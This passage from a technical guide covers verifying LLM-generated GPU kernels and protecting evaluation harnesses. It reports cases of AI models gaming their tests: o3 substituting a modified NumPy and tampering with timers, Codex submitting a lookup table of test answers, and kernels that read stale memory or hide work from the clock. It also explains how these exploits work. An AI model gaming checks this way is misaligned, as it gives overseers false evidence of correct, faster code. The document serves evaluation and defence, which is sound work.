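Tightening the tolerance can also distort the measured speedups. When Zhang and colleagues reduced theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup on them rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times. They attribute this to the tighter test rejecting correct kernels that add long lists of numbers in a different order. Those kernels tended to be slow, so rejecting them raised the average.

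### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* combined many of these tests in an August 2026 audit of 2,638 accepted kernels. The audit compared each kernel with its reference version on twelve requirements, which the paper calls gates. Two gates did not apply to these kernels, and a kernel can fail several of the other ten.

| Requirement | Accepted kernels that failed it |
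|---|---|
| Infinities and undefined numbers appear in the same places as in the reference output | 868 |
| Correct on varied values, including zeros and very large and small numbers | 608 |
| Correct at other shapes | 420 |
| Keeps 32-bit running totals when the input has 16-bit numbers | 352 |
| Stays within a calculated rounding limit when the order of addition changes | 351 |
| Correct in three number formats | 287 |
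| Treats extremely small numbers as the reference does | 238 |
| Correct on an input designed to expose a bad order of addition | 136 |
| Returns identical bits on five repeated runs | 126 |
| Leaves the output on the same device as the input | 45 |
| Correct gradients | did not apply |
| Fits the hardware's limits on memory and registers | did not apply |

Of the kernels, 62.1% violated at least one requirement, and 39.5% failed in ways that don't depend on how much numerical error is allowed. These kernels mishandled infinities or undefined numbers, gave different results on repeated runs, reused memory that held an earlier output, or crashed.

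The auditors also ran the standard five-input check on the same kernels. It accepted 1,487 that the audit rejected, and rejected only 14 that the audit accepted. A merely stricter check would also disagree with the standard one almost entirely in one direction, so this split doesn't support the auditors' claim that their audit is more than a stricter version of the standard check.

The cases the auditors examined by hand provide better evidence. Of the 31 kernels on which the two checks disagreed, they judged 16 to be plainly broken. Another eight had real errors that a loose tolerance might excuse, and seven fell outside what the audit should count. Most of the disputed rejections were therefore justified, but a noticeable share were not. Seven of the auditors' own kernels passed every applicable requirement, although the auditors had used six of them to set the thresholds.

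The 39.5% figure depends heavily on the requirement that kernels handle infinities and undefined numbers correctly. Of the 1,043 kernels counted in it, 868 failed that requirement. Without it, 229 kernels remain, or 8.7% of the total. The broader figure falls less, from 62.1% to 42.9%.

### Infinities and undefined numbers

The audit put infinities, which represent results too large for the number format, and NaNs, which mark undefined results, in the input. Each kernel had to return them wherever the reference version did, but many returned ordinary numbers instead.

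The auditors included these inputs because every kernel in the collection was offered as a direct replacement for a particular piece of code. If the old code passes on a NaN and the new code does not, the replacement has changed the behaviour. This can do harm, because a NaN is often the first sign that a training run has gone wrong, and a kernel that turns it into an ordinary number lets the run continue with corrupted data. During development, two separate bugs caused the auditors' own kernels to produce NaN, and the auditors noticed both because later steps had passed the NaN on.

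A developer may know that a kernel will only receive ordinary numbers. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculates running products along a row and stops when the product reaches zero. With ordinary numbers, every later product would also be zero, so stopping early saves time without changing the result. The result is wrong only if an infinity or NaN comes later in the row, because multiplying zero by either gives NaN. Zhang and colleagues counted this kernel among the four wrong ones that had passed their tests. Yet they described a larger group of kernels as only arguably incorrect, although most of those differed from their reference versions on NaN or other edge cases.

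The specification has to settle whether the kernel must match the reference version on inputs that contain infinities or NaN. It can reasonably exclude them if something else in the program guarantees that they never arrive, but a later rewrite could break that guarantee. For example, it might store an earlier step's totals in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504, and the kernel would then receive infinities on large inputs. Requiring the reference version's behaviour is the safer default. If that makes the kernel too slow, the program can scan each input and send any that contain infinities or NaN to the old code.

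### Testing the check with known-bad programs

A developer can test a check by giving it programs known to be wrong. The sorting check that compared each output with itself would have failed this test at once, because it accepts the empty function.

Du and colleagues took correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and made 10,303 altered copies, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus or a missing instruction for threads to wait for each other. Some changes make no difference to the output, so they counted only the 7,384 copies that they had found to fail on an input the correct kernel passed. The official five-input check missed 16.9% of these.

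The check missed 8.7% of faults in ordinary arithmetic, but 22.9% of faults at the edges of the data, 27.8% of faults in thread coordination, and 78.6% of faults that reduced precision. A developer who tried the check only on swapped plus and minus signs would have greatly overestimated how many faults it catches.

Du and colleagues also used these results to choose better tests. Two well-chosen inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five random ones. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, the two inputs still caught 94.8%. They then measured the improvements in *KernelBench-Verified*. The four sets of values added 4.0 percentage points to the detection rate, and the tighter tolerance added 4.5.

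The detection rate depends on the faults a developer thinks to include. Each of these kernels has one small change, whereas a language model may write a kernel that is wrong throughout. Before auditing the 2,638 kernels, the auditors confirmed that their verifier rejected 19 deliberately broken kernels. If those 19 were a random sample of all faults, the verifier could still miss up to 14.6% of faults, by the same bound that applies to passed tests. They were not a random sample, and a search for fast code does not select faults at random either.

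### Building a check in order

These results suggest an order in which to build a check. Each step relies on the ones before it.

1. Calculate the right answers in high precision, usually 64-bit arithmetic, and compare the ordinary reference version with them before testing any candidate. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench problems whose own reference versions fail the benchmark's tolerance in this comparison, one of them with errors of up to 0.74. No verdict on such a problem means anything. The reference and the candidate also need the same random starting weights. Agarwal and colleagues once forgot this and measured errors of 140% in three correct kernels.

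2. Vary the shapes and number formats within the range that the specification covers. The sizes should include 1, small odd numbers, and numbers just above a power of two, as well as ordinary sizes. If a kernel supports only one shape or format, it should stop with an error message when it receives another.

3. Add extreme inputs: zeros, negative numbers, very large and very small numbers, and infinities and NaN if the specification includes them. The check must compare any NaN with the reference output. One of Sarkar's checks treated every NaN in the output as an error and failed 94% of the runs of correct kernels. Very large inputs need a limit as well. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the rounding error can exceed the tolerance even in a correct kernel. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published testing method that ignored this limit, and it rejected correct kernels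 107 times.

4. Run the candidate repeatedly on the same input. If threads can interfere with each other, the result may be wrong only occasionally. An error that appears in one run out of 100 has only a 5% chance of appearing in five runs, and it takes 299 runs to raise that chance to 95%. The check should also keep the earlier outputs and look at them again afterwards. One kernel in the audit gained its speedup of 4.04 times by reusing the same memory for every result, so each new call overwrote the previous answer.

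5. Keep some tests hidden, and generate them only after the candidate is final. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could anticipate a fixed set of transformations like theirs, and that a model that learns which hidden test it failed could adjust its code to pass that test without fixing the error. Hidden tests also need protection from candidates that can read or alter the test harness.

6. Run the complete check on deliberately broken programs, all of which it must reject, and on correct ones, which it should accept. The broken programs should include an empty function, an output of all zeros, and a kernel that returns its input. A known-correct kernel exposed four of the ten measurement errors that Agarwal and colleagues found in their own work. Developers should repeat this step whenever they change the check, and add every wrong program that later turns out to have passed.

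## Keeping the tested code away from the test

Good test inputs and a correct comparison are not enough if the candidate can change what the harness compares or times. Many harnesses run the candidate inside their own process, which means that both are part of the same running program and share its memory. The candidate can then generally read and change all of that memory, including the expected answer, the arithmetic settings and the functions that read the clock.

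### An empty function that passes a correct comparison

Suppose the programmer has repaired the faulty sorting check, so that it compares the candidate's output with the reference version's. The routines now write their results to a new block of memory instead of sorting the list in place. After each reference run, the harness copies the result elsewhere and releases the block. This only marks the block as free, so the numbers stay there until something overwrites them. If the candidate then allocates a block of the same size, it may well get the same one.

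| Step | Contents of the block |
|---|---|
| The reference version sorts 3, 1, 2 and writes the result | 1, 2, 3 |
| The harness copies the result elsewhere and releases the block | 1, 2, 3 |
| The candidate asks for space for three numbers and gets this block | 1, 2, 3 |
| The candidate returns the block without writing to it | 1, 2, 3 |

The harness reads 1, 2, 3 in both places, so it accepts a routine that does nothing. Testing more lists would not help, because the reference version leaves the right answer in memory every time. In real use, the block would contain whatever other code had last stored there.

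A careful reader could have found the original mistake in the sorting check in a single line. Here the comparison is correct, and seeing the problem requires knowing how the computer allocates memory.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system whose harness had a memory fault of this kind. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated the 250 KernelBench problems from PyTorch, a standard neural network library, into CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The models then repeatedly rewrote the working kernels for speed. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations, but the median in the paper was 1.52 times, counting only the 186 problems where the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch.

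Outside users ran the published kernels and found a slowdown where Sakana had reported a speedup. One of them, Twitter user main_horse, helped the company trace the problem to a memory fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels bypass the correctness check.

Sakana already knew about this kind of fault. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported that the company had discarded some early results because kernels had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run, and had inspected its top kernels for exploitative code before publishing them. On 24 February Halfacree added a statement in which Sakana apologised, said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and promised to revise the paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarised a later interview in which Ha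 expected the real gain to be closer to 10% to 100%.

According to the paper, the fault affected only a small percentage of cases. Such a fault can still do a lot of damage, because the search keeps the fastest kernel it finds. The system also showed the models up to five accepted kernels as examples, ordered from slowest to fastest, so a kernel that had wrongly passed the check could appear last, as the best solution so far. The empty sorting routine does similar harm when it becomes the reference version for the next round.

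### The rebuilt benchmark

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents Sakana's replacement, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input sizes, random seeds and sets of starting weights, uses a tolerance of 0.00001, and times the kernel in more than one way.

They also ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench problems and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded more than 80 problems they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49 times, within the range Ha had predicted. They excluded most of these because a language model had judged the reference version inefficient.

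This drop does not measure wrong answers, since both kernels that the paper prints as examples of cheating give the right answer on ordinary inputs at the benchmark's sizes. One scored a 51-fold speedup on multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference version does the full multiplication, including the zeros, while the kernel multiplies each row by a single number. The other scored a 124-fold speedup on a long calculation that ends with a softmax over one number, which is always 1, so the kernel skips the calculation and returns a constant. An equivalence check should accept both, as it should accept the kernels that correctly return only zeros, and a developer whose own program contained such wasteful code would be glad to have them.

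Lange and colleagues report speedups on robust-kbench of up to 2.5 times for calculating a network's output, and smaller ones for calculating the gradients used in training. A kernel's speedup depends heavily on what it is compared with. One kernel is 12.52 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code, but only 0.18 times as fast as the code PyTorch's own compiler produces.

### Kinds of fault

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the faults the KernelBench team sees most often. The four kinds of fault have different consequences for a program that rewrites itself.

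| Fault | Why the test passes | What happens after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Work not done | Something else supplies the answer, or the test doesn't need the missing work | Wrong output once that help is gone |
| Stale result read as new | The right answer is already in memory | Wrong output when the data change |
| Work moved outside the timed interval | The clock stops before the work does | Right output but no real speedup, or wrong output if later code reads it too soon |
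| Call to the original code | The original code does the work | Right output at about the old speed, as long as the original still exists |

The faults often occur together. In the sorting example, the candidate does no work and passes because of a stale result.

A stale result can also come from the candidate's own earlier runs. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel-writing problems, describes kernels that calculated the answer during the correctness test, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Storing past answers can be a legitimate modification, but some of these kernels looked up the answer by the input's memory address instead of its contents, so they would return the old answer even if the data at that address had changed.

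A timer can miss work because a graphics processor runs separately from the program that gives it instructions. The program puts a task in a queue and carries on, so the timer must wait for the processor to finish. If the timer waits for only one of several queues, it misses the work in the others. As *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) explains, such a timer measures little more than the time taken to start the task, and the output may still pass a later correctness check because the work has finished by then.

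Calling the original code breaks the rules of a benchmark meant to measure kernel-writing skill. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists several disguised forms of this call that appeared during training, such as adding a new kernel that only copies the original's result, or one that runs but whose output is never used. For a self-optimising program, calling well-tested library code is often sensible. But if the program installs a candidate under the original's name, and the candidate calls the original by that name, it would call itself and never finish, even though it had passed every test.

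Similar problems affect larger software. GSO is a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software libraries without breaking them. In one attempt, OpenAI's o3 changed the Python environment so that the tests loaded a separately installed copy of the numerical library NumPy, to which o3 had added its own fast functions. The harness then timed that copy instead of the code o3 was supposed to improve.

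GSO used GPT-5 to compare each model's changes with the tests and an expert's solution, taking a majority vote over several verdicts. GPT-5 classed an average of 30% of attempts as gaming the benchmark, and 18% of all attempts both gamed it and passed its correctness tests. That figure fell to between 1% and 5% when GSO counted only attempts that reached at least 95% of the expert's speedup, because most of the shortcuts did not save enough time.

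### Accident and pursuit

A search can find such faults without understanding the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from evolutionary computation, in which a computer makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that score best. One evolved sorting program passed by returning an empty list. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct outputs, and every candidate then got a perfect score.

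A capable language model can recognise the fault and use it on purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 sometimes did this in timed tasks, by returning an answer that the scoring code had already calculated or by interfering with the timer. Comments in o3's code described one such shortcut, and when METR asked o3 ten times whether using it followed the user's intention, the model answered no every time.

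NIST, the US standards agency, described an experiment in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of the tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

Most cases are harder to classify. Forgetting to write part of an output is an ordinary programming mistake, and a search for speed would keep the resulting kernel whether or not the model had noticed anything odd about the harness. Sakana said its system had found a way to cheat, but the published account doesn't show whether the model noticed the flaw or just made a mistake. In a case from *SOL-ExecBench*, a candidate recorded operations to replay later. The work ran during the recording and produced the right output, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing. *SOL-ExecBench* calls this a sophisticated exploit, but a programmer who combined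 two libraries carelessly could have made the same mistake.

For measurement, NIST counts a result as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. This is the right rule for accepting or rejecting a rewrite, since a wrong kernel does the same damage either way. The model's understanding matters more when the developer repairs the harness. After a repair, a blind search can find another exploit only by chance, whereas a model that understands the harness can look for one deliberately. The KernelBench team reports that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the known ones, and that they are often harder to detect.

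### Countermeasures and what each one catches

The harness should run the candidate in a separate process and give it only the inputs. The expected answers, the comparison and the clock stay in the harness's process. The candidate then can't search the harness's memory for the answer, replace the timing functions, or leave changed settings behind for the next test. *SOL-ExecBench* uses a new process for each submission and prepares the reference outputs separately, but it then sends those outputs to the process that runs the candidate, so it still has to check for tampering there. Separate processes also give no protection if the candidate can write to the harness's files, as the deleted target files showed.

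The harness can supply the output memory itself and fill it with a known value before the candidate runs. Any location the candidate fails to write will still hold that value. Zero is a bad choice because a tolerance may accept zeros when the right answers are small. NaN is better, provided the comparison rejects unexpected NaNs. The harness can also run the candidate twice with different fill values. If the output changes, the candidate is probably using memory it never wrote.

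If the reference version runs after the candidate, no correct answer exists in memory when the candidate runs. In a shared process, however, this order lets the candidate affect the reference. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes candidates that changed the arithmetic precision for the whole process, which can slow down the reference or make the candidate look faster. Its harness restores the correct settings before timing the reference. It also keeps the reference output in memory until the comparison is over, so the candidate can't receive the same block of memory.

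Timing a kernel from outside its own process catches work hidden in other queues, threads or processes. *RealisticTritonBench* puts the kernel into a complete AI model and measures the running time from a separate process. Hidden work either adds to that time or finishes too late and spoils the model's output. However, this measurement is less sensitive. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the running time, doubling its speed saves only 2.5% of the total, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

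A simple calculation also exposes some impossible speedups:

```
minimum time  =  the larger of   operations / peak operations per second
                          and    bytes moved / peak bytes per second
```

In the KernelBench team's example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the calculation takes at least 0.14 milliseconds, longer than the minimum of 0.03 milliseconds for moving the data. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) reports physically impossible scores that got past the verifier in open competitions with public evaluation code. A measured time below the limit is a reason to investigate a kernel but not to reject it automatically, because a correct kernel that returns a constant could be that fast. A slow kernel that skips half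 its work could still take longer than the limit, so this check would not catch it.

Using new inputs for every run catches stored answers, but only if the harness also checks the output of the timed runs. Otherwise a candidate can compute the answer during the correctness test and return an old one during timing. *SOL-ExecBench* copies the inputs to new addresses before each timed run, which prevents lookup by address. A candidate could still recognise repeated values, so changing the values too is safer.

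Someone still has to read the code, because comparing outputs can't catch a candidate that gets the correct output by calling the original code. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* uses an automatic scan to reject candidates that define no kernel of their own or that alter the timing or evaluation code. Such scans can miss code that is hard to read. Some submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* carried ready-made machine code disguised as text, which got around any review of the source.

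These protections also cause false rejections. *SOL-ExecBench* forbids using several queues because candidates hid work in them, although this is also a normal way to speed up a program. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Ascend AI chips, tries to keep legitimate low-level operations available. It gives credit for speed only when the harness can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the candidate.

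### Where reviewers go wrong

Language models can read far more code than people can, but they make many mistakes. Lange and colleagues tuned three model reviewers to predict whether a kernel would compile, use memory correctly and give the right numbers. Their accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73%, on sets where half the kernels were correct and guessing would have scored 50%. These figures are rough because each set had only 30 kernels. The reviewers still helped choose which kernels to test. For kernels that calculate outputs, they raised the share of tested kernels that worked from 55–70% to 80–85%. This is a good use for the reviewers because the real test comes afterwards, but one that is wrong about the numbers in about a quarter of cases would be far too weak as the final check.

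Different review methods can also miss different cases. METR compared a model reviewer with manual inspection of unusually high scores on the same set of runs. Both methods found two genuine cases of cheating, the model alone found two more, and the inspection alone found one. Both also raised many false alarms, so people had to check the results. Using two methods therefore helps, though comparing them doesn't reveal cases that both missed.

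Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 independently review kernels that had already been run on their hidden tests. They confirmed six more cases in which a kernel gained speed or saved memory illegitimately. Each reviewer saw the reference version, the kernel's code and its measured gains, and had to decide whether the kernel would be correct for arbitrary inputs.

Some disagreements arise because reviewers are asked different questions. In a GSO task, GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function by storing the answer for each of the 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs. GSO's developers call this gaming because it speeds up only the case that some tests use and drops other features of the function. The stored values are all correct, so a reviewer asked only about them should accept the change, while one asked whether it can replace the whole function should reject it. The reviewer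 therefore needs the same specification as the equivalence check, including the features that other code relies on.

People make mistakes too, and METR notes that recognising a shortcut can require careful reading and knowledge of the task. The KernelBench team recommends focusing this careful review on the highest scores. *SOL-ExecBench* has a model review every submission. A person also reviews any kernel proposed as the new standard for scoring speed, because a faulty standard would distort every later score.

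## Why choosing the fastest candidate selects the checker's mistakes

Even a careful check in a well-isolated harness will accept some wrong programs. The loop installs the fastest accepted candidate, and wrong programs are often faster than correct ones. Even if few accepted candidates are wrong, the loop is therefore more likely to install one of them than if it chose at random.

*Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) describes a typical selection rule in a system where a small language model writes GPU kernels. The model writes four candidates per turn, and the evaluator ranks correct kernels above incorrect ones, then faster ones above slower ones. The system submits the best candidate from any turn, so further refinement "can never make the submission worse", but only if the evaluator makes no mistakes. If it wrongly accepts a fast kernel, the system will submit that kernel instead of a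 slower, correct one.

### Why wrong programs are often faster

A correct program has to do a certain amount of work, which sets a minimum running time. A kernel that applies ReLU to a table of numbers, for example, has to read every number. A wrong program can skip the work, so it has no such minimum. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged scored a 374-fold speedup, the highest Zhang and colleagues saw in the benchmark. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* calls the speedup and the defect of one kernel in the audit of 2,638 "the same fact", because that kernel gained its speed by reusing the same memory for every result.

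Many mistakes save no time, though. A kernel that adds where it should subtract does as much work as a correct one. In GSO, the benchmark of speedups to software libraries, most shortcuts that passed the tests were too slow to match an expert's solution.

### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates. Of these, 100 are correct, and the fastest of them is twice as fast as the reference version. The other 900 are wrong, and the check passes each of them with probability f, independently of the others. Assume the worst case, in which every wrong candidate that passes is faster than every correct one.

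The winner is then wrong whenever at least one of the 900 passes:

```
P(winner is wrong)  =  1 − (1 − f)^900
```

| False acceptance rate f | Wrong candidates that pass, on average | Wrong share of accepted candidates | Chance that the winner is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 8.3% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.9% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.09% | 8.6% |

An audit of accepted programs would measure the third column, but the fourth column describes the program that gets installed. When f is 0.1%, more than 99% of accepted candidates are correct, but the fastest one is more likely than not to be wrong.

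The size of the search matters as much as f, so making the search ten times larger cancels out a tenfold improvement in the check. If f stays at 0.1% and the proportions are the same, the winner is wrong 8.6% of the time in a search with 100 candidates and 99.99% of the time in one with 10,000.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines systems that accept any program that passes an imperfect test. It shows that repeated attempts can raise a model's accuracy only up to a limit, because more attempts do not make a passing program more likely to be correct. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Choosing the fastest passing program is riskier, and in the example accuracy falls towards zero as the search grows instead of levelling off.

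### If the assumptions change

If wrong programs were no faster than correct ones, the winner would be like a random draw from the accepted candidates. With f at 1%, the winner would be wrong about 8% of the time instead of nearly always. In an intermediate case, one in ten of the falsely accepted candidates is faster than every correct one, and the rest are slower than the best correct one. This has the same effect as dividing f by ten, so the risk of choosing a wrong program at f = 1% is 59%.

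Candidates from the same language model also tend to share mistakes. Suppose the 900 wrong candidates form nine groups of 100, and the candidates in each group share a fault and pass or fail together. The check then has nine chances to make a mistake instead of 900, and with f at 1% the risk falls to 8.6%. The average number of falsely accepted candidates is still nine, because each group that passes adds 100 wrong programs. If a group passes, a second search with the same model and check will probably find the same fault, so two searches that agree on a winner provide little extra evidence that it is correct.

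Some searches, such as the AI CUDA Engineer's, show the model the best candidates so far. This can also raise f during the search, because the model may copy the feature that let a wrong candidate pass the check.

### The false acceptance rate is usually unknown

Developers can easily count the candidates a check rejects, but those counts don't show how many wrong ones it accepts. *KernelOPT* (2026), a system that searches for faster kernels, logged 167 rejection messages from its high-precision check, including repeats. According to the paper, estimating false acceptances would require independently checking the outputs that passed.

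Even an audit of accepted programs doesn't determine f. In the example, 8.3% of accepted candidates are wrong when f is 1%. If the search had instead produced 900 correct candidates and 100 wrong, the same 8.3% would mean the check had passed 81 of the 100 wrong ones. The share of wrong programs can also differ greatly between collections. *A Contract-Grade Verifier* found violations in 62.1% of its main collection but in only 20.2% of 213 kernels from Sakana's archive, after excluding failures in number formats those kernels did not support.

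Running the check on deliberately broken programs gives a direct estimate of f. The standard five-input KernelBench check missed 16.9% of the faults that Du and colleagues planted. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 25 wrong candidates passes is 99%. The winner wouldn't necessarily be wrong 99% of the time, because many planted faults, such as a swapped plus sign, save no time.

### Gains that disappear outside the test

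*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, measured how often an AI system improves its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), of Weco AI, reprint the full study in *SpecBench*, their later benchmark of larger programs.

Three language models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) each tried to improve code over 100 steps. The researchers showed them only a public score but also measured a private one.

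- On 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the speedup of the kernel by itself. The private score was the speed of training a complete AI model that used the kernel.
- On 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of tasks such as scheduling and packing, the public score covered a few test cases and the private score covered the full set.

Zhao and colleagues counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking.

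They also compared how often the agents succeeded on the public and private KernelBench measures. The gap was 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100. They suggest that the agents find most real gains early and that later steps increasingly find false ones. Some of the rise may occur simply because a task can add to the gap only after an agent has found a public gain, and an agent has more chances to find one in 100 steps than in 10.

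In some runs, the agent also reviewed its past changes and scores to judge whether it was exploiting the test. Its verdict went into later prompts, but the tests stayed the same.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Hacking on KernelBench | Hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
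| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Self-review is a poor substitute for a better check. Reviewing each new best score helped most on KernelBench but did the most harm on ALE-Bench. Reviews after 15% of steps helped while reviews after 10% or 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so that improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

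These hacking rates do not estimate f, because hacking as the study counts it overlaps only partly with false acceptance. The study counts a kernel as hacking if it returns exactly the right output and is faster by itself but does not speed up training because other steps take most of the time. An equivalence check should accept that kernel. A kernel that returns the right output but no gradients also counts if training then fails, but accepting it is a false acceptance only if the specification included gradients. The ALE-Bench tasks have no reference output, so hacking there means fitting the code too closely to the public cases. The study could also miss some false acceptances, because a slightly wrong kernel that makes training faster may count as a real gain.

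### Whether more search makes it worse

*SpecBench* partly supports the claim that the problem grows with more search. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents see tests of individual features, and hidden tests use those features together. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the two pass rates at each step. For the agents Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew late in the search, and the largest gaps often grew too. But the typical gap stayed fairly steady under one strategy, which always builds on the best candidate so far. More search did not reliably remove the problem in any setting.

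One run shows the selection effect clearly, although the score was the number of tests passed, not speed. Codex had to write a C compiler. An early candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests, which Codex had obtained by running them through an existing compiler. The search chose the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

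Hacking can also fall during a long search. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop kept the seven that beat the previous best score on tests hidden from the agent being rewritten. On kernel tasks that were not used for selection, the hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one. The rate was 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

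This result doesn't contradict the workshop study, because the loop chose rewrites by their hidden scores. It suggests that a long search is less dangerous if candidates cannot optimise directly for the measure used to select them. The evidence is limited, because the test had only 38 combinations of kernel and training task, and the fall was from about 21 cases to 12. The researchers also could not tell which rewrites had caused the fall. One possible cause is an instruction in the final agent's prompts reminding the model that hidden tests will score its code. In addition, the same company produced all three studies.

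### A speed limit before the search

Before the search begins, the developer can calculate the hardware's minimum time for a task, which limits the possible speedup. The ReLU task uses a table of 4,096 × 393,216 numbers. Reading them and writing the results moves about 12.9 billion bytes. The Nvidia H200 processor that Zhang, Yu and colleagues used for *KernelBench-Verified* can move at most 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so the task takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives a time of about 7 milliseconds for the task on the slower H100. If PyTorch took that long on the H200, a correct kernel could be at most 2.6 times as fast. The developer can therefore rule out a 374-fold speedup without looking at any output.

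The loop should treat a time below the limit as an error and keep the old code until someone has explained the result. The limit may be wrong for the task. *SOL-ExecBench*, for example, calculates its limits from the shapes of the inputs and ignores their values, so its developers review both the kernel and the limit when a time falls below it. The Stanford lab also recommends looking more closely at kernels that come very near the limit, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the hardware.

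The limit can miss wrong kernels that are much faster than correct ones. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time, so a wrong kernel for the same task could be several times faster than that one without setting off the alarm.

### A stricter check for a larger search

The check needs to become stricter as the number of candidates grows. With W wrong candidates and the worst-case assumption about their speed, keeping the risk of a wrong winner at or below 5% requires

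```
f  ≤  1 − 0.95^(1/W)     (about 0.05/W when W is large)
```

If a search produces 900 wrong candidates, the check must pass no more than about one wrong program in 17,500. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would have to test the check on about 52,600 programs known to be wrong, or 58 for every wrong candidate in the search, and it would have to reject them all. Those programs would also have to resemble the ones the search produces. Few developers could do this for a large search, so it may be more practical to consider fewer candidates or add a second check.

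Giving the agent more tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task rose by 25.

### Rechecking the winner

The second check should use tests that played no part in the search. Suppose that in the invented example each check passes 1% of the wrong programs it receives (so f is 1%), and that their errors are unrelated. The developer then has to decide what to do when the winner fails the second check.

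If the program keeps its old code whenever the second check rejects the fastest candidate, it installs a wrong candidate only about 1% of the time. But the fastest candidate is nearly always wrong, so the program hardly ever gets faster. If it instead moves down the list until a candidate passes, it will usually reach a correct one. But it tests about nine wrong candidates on the way, and each could pass by mistake, so the risk of installing a wrong one rises to 8.6%. Using the second check repeatedly makes it part of the search, which then selects for that check's mistakes as well.

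Srikanth and colleagues faced a similar problem because they had already used their hidden scores to help choose among 99 rewrites. So they compared the agents again on four benchmarks that had not influenced the choice.

The second check needs different kinds of inputs or a different method, such as comparing complete training runs, because new tests of the same kind would repeat the first check's mistakes.

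### Investigating large jumps

A sudden improvement is a good reason to examine a candidate, but its size does not show whether the candidate is correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe all of these kernels in *KernelBench-Verified*:

| Task | Speedup | Correct? | Where the speedup comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 374× | no | returns its input unchanged |
| A calculation that always gives zero | 235× | yes | returns zeros immediately |
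| GELU | 8.5× | yes | does seven operations in one pass |
| Average of a large labelled table | 8.3× | no | avoids storing a large intermediate table |
| Running product | 4.3× | only without later infinities or NaN | stops when the product reaches zero |
| Scaling a list of numbers to a standard length | 1.1× | not for every input | uses a constant instead of measuring the length |

The last three passed the researchers' hidden tests and were found only when two language models reviewed the code of the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. A developer who investigated only large speedups would have missed the one with a speedup of 1.1 times.

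An alarm also has to be able to change the outcome. To guard against lucky high scores, the final agent in Srikanth and colleagues' experiment lowered each candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. But this left the candidates in the same order, so it never changed which one the agent chose.

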